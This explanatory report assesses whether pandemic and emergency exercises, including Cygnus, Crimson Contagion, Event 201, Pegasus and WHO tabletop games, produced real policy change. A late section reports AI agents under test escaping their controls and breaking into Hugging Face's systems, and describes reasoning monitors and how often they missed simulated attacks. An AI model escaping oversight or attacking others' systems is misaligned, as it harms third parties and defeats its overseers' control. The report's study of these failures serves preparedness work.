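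The exercise produced 12 actions, including writing a briefing paper on South Korea, planning how to expand testing for MERS, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The Department of Health was supposed to assign the actions but never did. The department's most senior civil servant told the Inquiry that some had been partly completed. Nobody finished the paper on South Korea or the work on quarantine. In September 2020, the department acknowledged that understanding more fully how Asian countries had responded might have helped it start building testing systems earlier.

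Councils couldn't fill the gap because they didn't know about it. The Local Government Association first heard of Alice in autumn 2022, through the Inquiry. Its chief executive said that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed local plans. A public report would have let other organisations act on the findings, even if it hadn't persuaded ministers to spend more.

Another British exercise had a better result. In March 2015, four English hospital centres practised receiving Ebola patients. Each was confident that it could manage one patient, but treating several at once raised serious problems. Shortly afterwards, the government created a programme for dangerous infectious diseases, which set up four new treatment centres with two beds each. The Inquiry considers this a notable success for small outbreaks. However, the exercise may not have been the main cause, since the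 health service says it set up the programme because of the continuing threat from airborne diseases such as MERS.

South Korea offers a more direct example. Reuters reported in March 2020 that about two dozen South Korean infectious disease specialists had held a tabletop exercise on 17 December 2019 in which a family returned from China with an unknown pneumonia. The team worked out how to identify the pathogen and test for it, and used these methods when the first suspected COVID-19 patient appeared a month later. The specialists who did the exercise were also the people who would have to act on it. They could move quickly because South Korea had expanded its laboratories after the MERS outbreak, so the exercise deserves only part of the credit.

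### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran the Crimson Contagion exercises from January to August 2019. In the scenario, tourists bring a new flu virus home from China, 110 million Americans fall ill and 586,000 die. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part in the main four-day exercise in August.

The draft after-action report, which The New York Times published in March 2020, found that participants were confused about which federal agency was in charge. The health department lacked the money and clear legal powers to lead the response. States didn't know how to request equipment, and American factories couldn't make enough protective gear and other medical supplies.

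Much of this then happened during the COVID-19 pandemic. The health department led the federal response until March 2020, when FEMA, the federal disaster agency, took over coordination. Hospitals ran short of masks, and states bid against one another for them. The exercise had identified these weaknesses even though its scenario used a different virus.

The White House told the newspaper that it had responded to the exercise with an executive order to improve flu vaccines. President Trump signed that order in September 2019, about five weeks after the exercise, so officials may already have been working on it. Better flu vaccines also would not have protected people against a coronavirus.

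American officials had a better excuse than British ones because they had only five months between the exercise and the first confirmed American case, while Britain had more than three years after Cygnus. Five months was too short to build a mask factory, but it was long enough to decide which agency would lead and to tell the states how to ask for supplies, and neither would have cost much.

### Dark Winter, Clade X and Event 201

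Dark Winter, Clade X and Event 201 were exercises lasting a day or two in which well-known people had to make decisions together. What is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security helped organise all three.

In the June 2001 exercise Dark Winter, former senator Sam Nunn played a president facing a smallpox attack on three states. He and his advisers had to decide who should get about 12 million doses of vaccine and whether to restrict travel. By the end, the vaccine had nearly run out and the disease was still spreading. Critics thought the scenario overstated transmission by having each patient infect ten others.

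In 2001, months after the Dark Winter exercise, the US government ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American. The exercise probably helped officials picture the danger, and its admirers often credit it with the order. But the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters came between the exercise and the order, and the government had already ordered 40 million doses in 2000, so it might well have bought the rest without Dark Winter.

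Clade X took place in Washington in May 2018. Former officials and a serving member of Congress, Susan Brooks, played presidential advisers during a pandemic that a terrorist group had started with an engineered virus. They argued over travel bans, how far the government should control health care, and who should get the first vaccine. The virus had killed 150 million people worldwide by the end of the exercise. The organisers recommended learning to make new vaccines within months instead of years. Brooks went on to sponsor a pandemic preparedness bill, and a version of it became law in 2019. Congress had to renew the previous law anyway, so it is hard to say how much difference Clade X made.

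Event 201, a pandemic exercise held in New York on 18 October 2019, had 15 players from business, government and public health, including the head of China's disease control agency. Johns Hopkins organised it with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. In the scenario, a new coronavirus spread from pigs to farmers in Brazil and killed 65 million people in 18 months. The players discussed how to share out medical supplies, keep trade and travel going, pay for the response and deal with false information.

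COVID-19 emerged within weeks of the exercise, and people online claimed that the organisers had predicted the pandemic or even planned it. In January 2020 the Johns Hopkins centre replied that the exercise was not a prediction and that its figure of 65 million deaths didn't apply to the new virus. A coronavirus was a reasonable choice for the scenario because two others, SARS and MERS, had already caused deadly outbreaks. The organisers had also broadcast the exercise online, which makes a secret plot unlikely.

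The exercise's organisers published their recommendations in January 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading in Wuhan. Nobody could have carried out much of the advice in time, so the pandemic didn't test whether the advice was good.

### Will Pegasus be different?

The Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also wants governments to publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six, listing what each organisation will do. During planning, it wants outside experts to challenge the organisers' assumptions, such as the assumption that the next pandemic will be flu.

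Exercise Pegasus is the first big test of whether the government has learned this. It involved thousands of people from all four nations of the UK. Baroness Merron said in a ministerial statement on 4 November 2025 that the live part had ended and that a further phase, on recovery, would follow in 2026. In January 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that officials had included interim findings from the exercise in the draft of a new pandemic strategy (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

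The board created after Cygnus never finished updating the UK's 2011 flu strategy. The government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* replaced it on 25 March 2026, and the government has also promised about £1 billion for health protection over the current spending period. This is a better start than Cygnus had, but the government says the strategy isn't a plan for responding to a pandemic and doesn't set out who would do what. The strategy's improvements for England should be in place by 2030.

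Outsiders can't yet link the money to the exercise, because the government doesn't plan to publish the full findings until winter 2026. None seem to have appeared by late November. The Inquiry's three-month deadline would have fallen in early February 2026 if counted from the end of the live part, or at the end of November if counted from the end of the summer, when the recovery phase should have been over. Scotland has given itself longer, and the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) repeats a promise to publish lessons within six months of each exercise, "to the extent possible".

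When the Pegasus report comes out, readers can check whether it includes problems missing from the March strategy. If every finding matches a promise already in the strategy, officials may have acted quickly, or they may have chosen findings that fit the strategy.

### What the evaluations measured

Many health exercises leave no report that an outsider can check. Copper and colleagues (2020), in *Simulation exercises and after action reviews*, could obtain reports for only 56 of the 117 exercises they looked at, all supported by the World Health Organization between 2016 and 2019. Skryabina and colleagues (2017), in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, reviewed published studies and found that exercises tend to improve participants' knowledge and confidence, but found much less evidence about how organisations performed afterwards.

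*PIPDeploy* (Ghiga, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) describes a WHO board game for officials who would have to distribute vaccines in a flu pandemic. Players work in teams of up to five for an imaginary country, Timoa, which makes no vaccine of its own. Over a day they complete five missions, on planning, law, public communication, supply chains and vaccine safety.

Most of each mission is discussion. In the last ten minutes, teams roll dice to move around a board and collect cards that stand for preparations, such as arrangements for importing vaccine. They can also draw penalty cards, which cancel preparations. The team that completes the most lines of cards wins. Luck affects the result a good deal, so winning is weak evidence of a good vaccine plan. The original design had no winner, but participants in the first trial competed anyway.

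WHO ran the game in five cities in 2019, and three of the workshops included a questionnaire. Everyone who answered said the game was relevant to their job and had taught them something that would help their country prepare. The number of respondents is a little unclear, because Ghiga and colleagues mention 69 for one question and 79 for another. The questionnaire recorded only participants' opinions.

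Ghiga and colleagues also report that countries later set up working groups, reviewed their rules for importing vaccines, trained staff and tested their plans again. This is much better evidence than the questionnaire, but they don't say how many countries took each step, or whether any had intended to before the game. COVID-19 vaccination soon provided a real test, and a researcher could still check whether countries that had played the game produced a vaccination plan faster than similar countries that had not. The comparison would need to allow for earlier experience, because in 2009 countries that already ran yearly flu vaccination tended to have their plans ready sooner.

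Chugh, Akande and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, report on a WHO tabletop exercise held in four countries in 2022 and 2023. Organisers adapted the scenario to each country. For example, COVID-19 had reached the Cook Islands only after vaccines were available there, so the exercise there had a cat flu arrive before a vaccine existed.

| Country | Participants | One problem they found | One step they proposed |
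|---|---|---|---|
| Cook Islands | 57 | Hard to tell whether animal or human health officials should coordinate the early response | Write an action plan with priorities and budgets |
| Costa Rica | 21 | Many participants didn't know the national strategy for communicating health risks | Review the strategy, share it and revive the commission on risk communication |
| Lebanon | 30 | No coordination at local level | Clarify roles and work out how to involve towns, schools and businesses |
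| Mongolia | 37 | Unclear which agency leads when bird flu spreads to people | Set up a senior planning group, with the deputy prime minister in the chair |

These findings are useful because a country can decide before an outbreak which agency will lead, without having to build anything. Mongolia's participants even suggested a powerful authority to take responsibility for the work. At the end of the exercise, more than 85 per cent of respondents in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were "better prepared for a future health emergency". But by then their countries had only found problems and had not had time to fix them.

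Chugh and colleagues published their article 15 months after the last of the four exercises. They report that Mongolia was still deciding how to extend its flu plan to other diseases, but mostly don't say which proposed steps anyone had carried out. They recommend monitoring action plans and agreeing in advance how agencies will share responsibility, which would make a follow-up study fairly easy.

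A more recent South Korean exercise has a similar gap. *Implementation of Risk Communication Tabletop Exercise and Areas for Improvement* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-hour exercise on 1 June 2026 in which 21 press and communication staff at the country's disease control agency worked through outbreaks of Ebola and bird flu. They had seen the scenarios two weeks earlier, because the organisers wanted to test procedures rather than reaction speed. The staff already had good checklists for briefings but lacked ready-made graphics, agreed roles for outside experts and a staffing plan for each alert level.

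Lee and colleagues sort the improvements into five areas but give no owners, budgets or deadlines. The agency may have set these internally, but publishing an owner and deadline for each improvement would have let readers check the results a year later. RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative have also published recommendations from their recent exercises on AI and biology, but nobody seems to have traced a changed law or budget to those recommendations.

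### AI agents and the missing response plan

AI exercises have had one partial test. In October 2025, Smith and colleagues listed the three capabilities that players of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario most wanted to have in place before an attack by rogue AI agents.

Nine months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. The real attack was far smaller than the one in RAND's scenario, but it allows a rough comparison with the players' list.

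| What RAND's players wanted | What the July attack showed |
|---|---|
| A fast way to find out who or what is attacking | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack a week after it ended |
| A detailed response plan before the crisis | OpenAI overhauled its response system after the attack |
| Tougher essential services | Very little, because the agents attacked a software company and not a power or water system |

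Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes OpenAI's new response system, in which an AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

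If that is right, the company could have had a useful warning system before July without any new scientific discovery. But OpenAI made the claim when it already knew what the agents had done, and it is easier to catch an attack after studying it. A more convincing test would use new attacks that the people who built the monitor haven't seen. Anthropic has tried something like this with its own monitoring. Axios reports that in ten trials with 40 simulated attacks, the system caught 8 of the attacks every time and missed half of the 40 every time.

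The RAND players had identified the right kinds of gaps, but this doesn't show that the exercise improved anything. They were advising an imaginary president, whereas a company had to deal with the real attack. Axios reports that OpenAI's overhaul followed the attack, and there is no sign that RAND's report led to it.

Gruetzemacher (2026), who helped design Intelligence Rising, had also noticed the missing plans. He wrote in May that there was a lot of work on preventing AI systems from escaping human control but very little on what to do if one did. He proposed planning how to contain and stop such a system, and how to limit the harm if that failed.

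Governments and companies had practised together two years earlier. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports on a joint exercise that June about a cyberattack involving an important AI system. Participants said such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA drew on this exercise and a later one to publish a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents. The playbook was voluntary, though, and mostly concerned people attacking AI systems, whereas in July 2026 the AI agents were the attackers.

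### The companies plan for the day after

In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. According to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, their scenarios include one in which a swarm of AI agents escapes from a test and another in which a criminal finds a new use for existing models. The executives think the most likely disaster is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, electricity or water. Several industry insiders expected a major incident within six to twelve months.

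Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that OpenAI confirmed its teams hold "preparedness exercises" and said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), Ya Libnan's copy of the Axios article, says the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The companies don't expect regulation to pass now, but want to influence the laws politicians will turn to after a disaster.

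Some of this is sensible, because Congress would have to act fast after an AI disaster and would need people who can explain whether a proposal such as a compulsory off switch would work. But the companies have a strong interest in which laws pass. An exercise about angry voters and new regulation helps a company prepare for the political damage, but it won't help a hospital that has lost power.

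OpenAI's exercises may also cover technical emergencies, since its statement mentions a range of scenarios. Outsiders can't tell, because the news reports don't describe any findings or resulting changes. The companies could publish a short account of each exercise without helping attackers. The account would only need to list the type of emergency, the number of problems found, who is responsible for fixing each one and whether they have done so.

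### What would show that an exercise caused a change?

When an organisation changes a plan after an exercise, the exercise may not have caused the change. To check, a researcher would first look at what the organisation intended beforehand. For example, if a draft budget from before the exercise already includes a new stockpile, the exercise can't have been the original reason for the stockpile, though it may have saved it from cuts. The case for crediting the exercise is stronger if it revealed something that nobody had written down before, and the document approving the change mentions it.

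The researcher should also look for other events in the same period that could have led to the same decision, such as a real outbreak, a change of government or a newspaper scandal. It helps to interview the officials who controlled the money as well as the organisers of the exercise, because the organisers have a reason to think it mattered.

A fair experiment is possible when there are many similar organisations. Suppose 40 regional health authorities all want to run an outbreak exercise. The government picks 20 at random to run it this year, and the others wait until next year. Inspectors list the weaknesses in every authority's plans at the start and return 12 months later, without knowing which authorities are in which group. If the first group has fixed an average of 11 weaknesses and the second group 8, the exercise accounts for about 3. An authority that counted only its own fixes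 would have credited the exercise with all of them.

The same experiment could test whether extra support after the debrief helps authorities fix the weaknesses an exercise reveals. Ten of the 20 authorities that run the exercise could get only the usual report, while the other ten also get a named person responsible for fixing each weakness, a small budget and a date for a second inspection. If the second group fixes many more problems, governments should probably spend less on staging large exercises and more on follow-up over the next year.

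A plan that was changed after an exercise may still be bad, so the inspectors could finish with an unannounced drill based on a different disease. Staff might have an hour to find out who is in charge, how many tests the laboratories can run that week and where the masks are. An authority that has only learned to handle the original scenario will struggle, as Britain did when it had planned for flu but faced a coronavirus.
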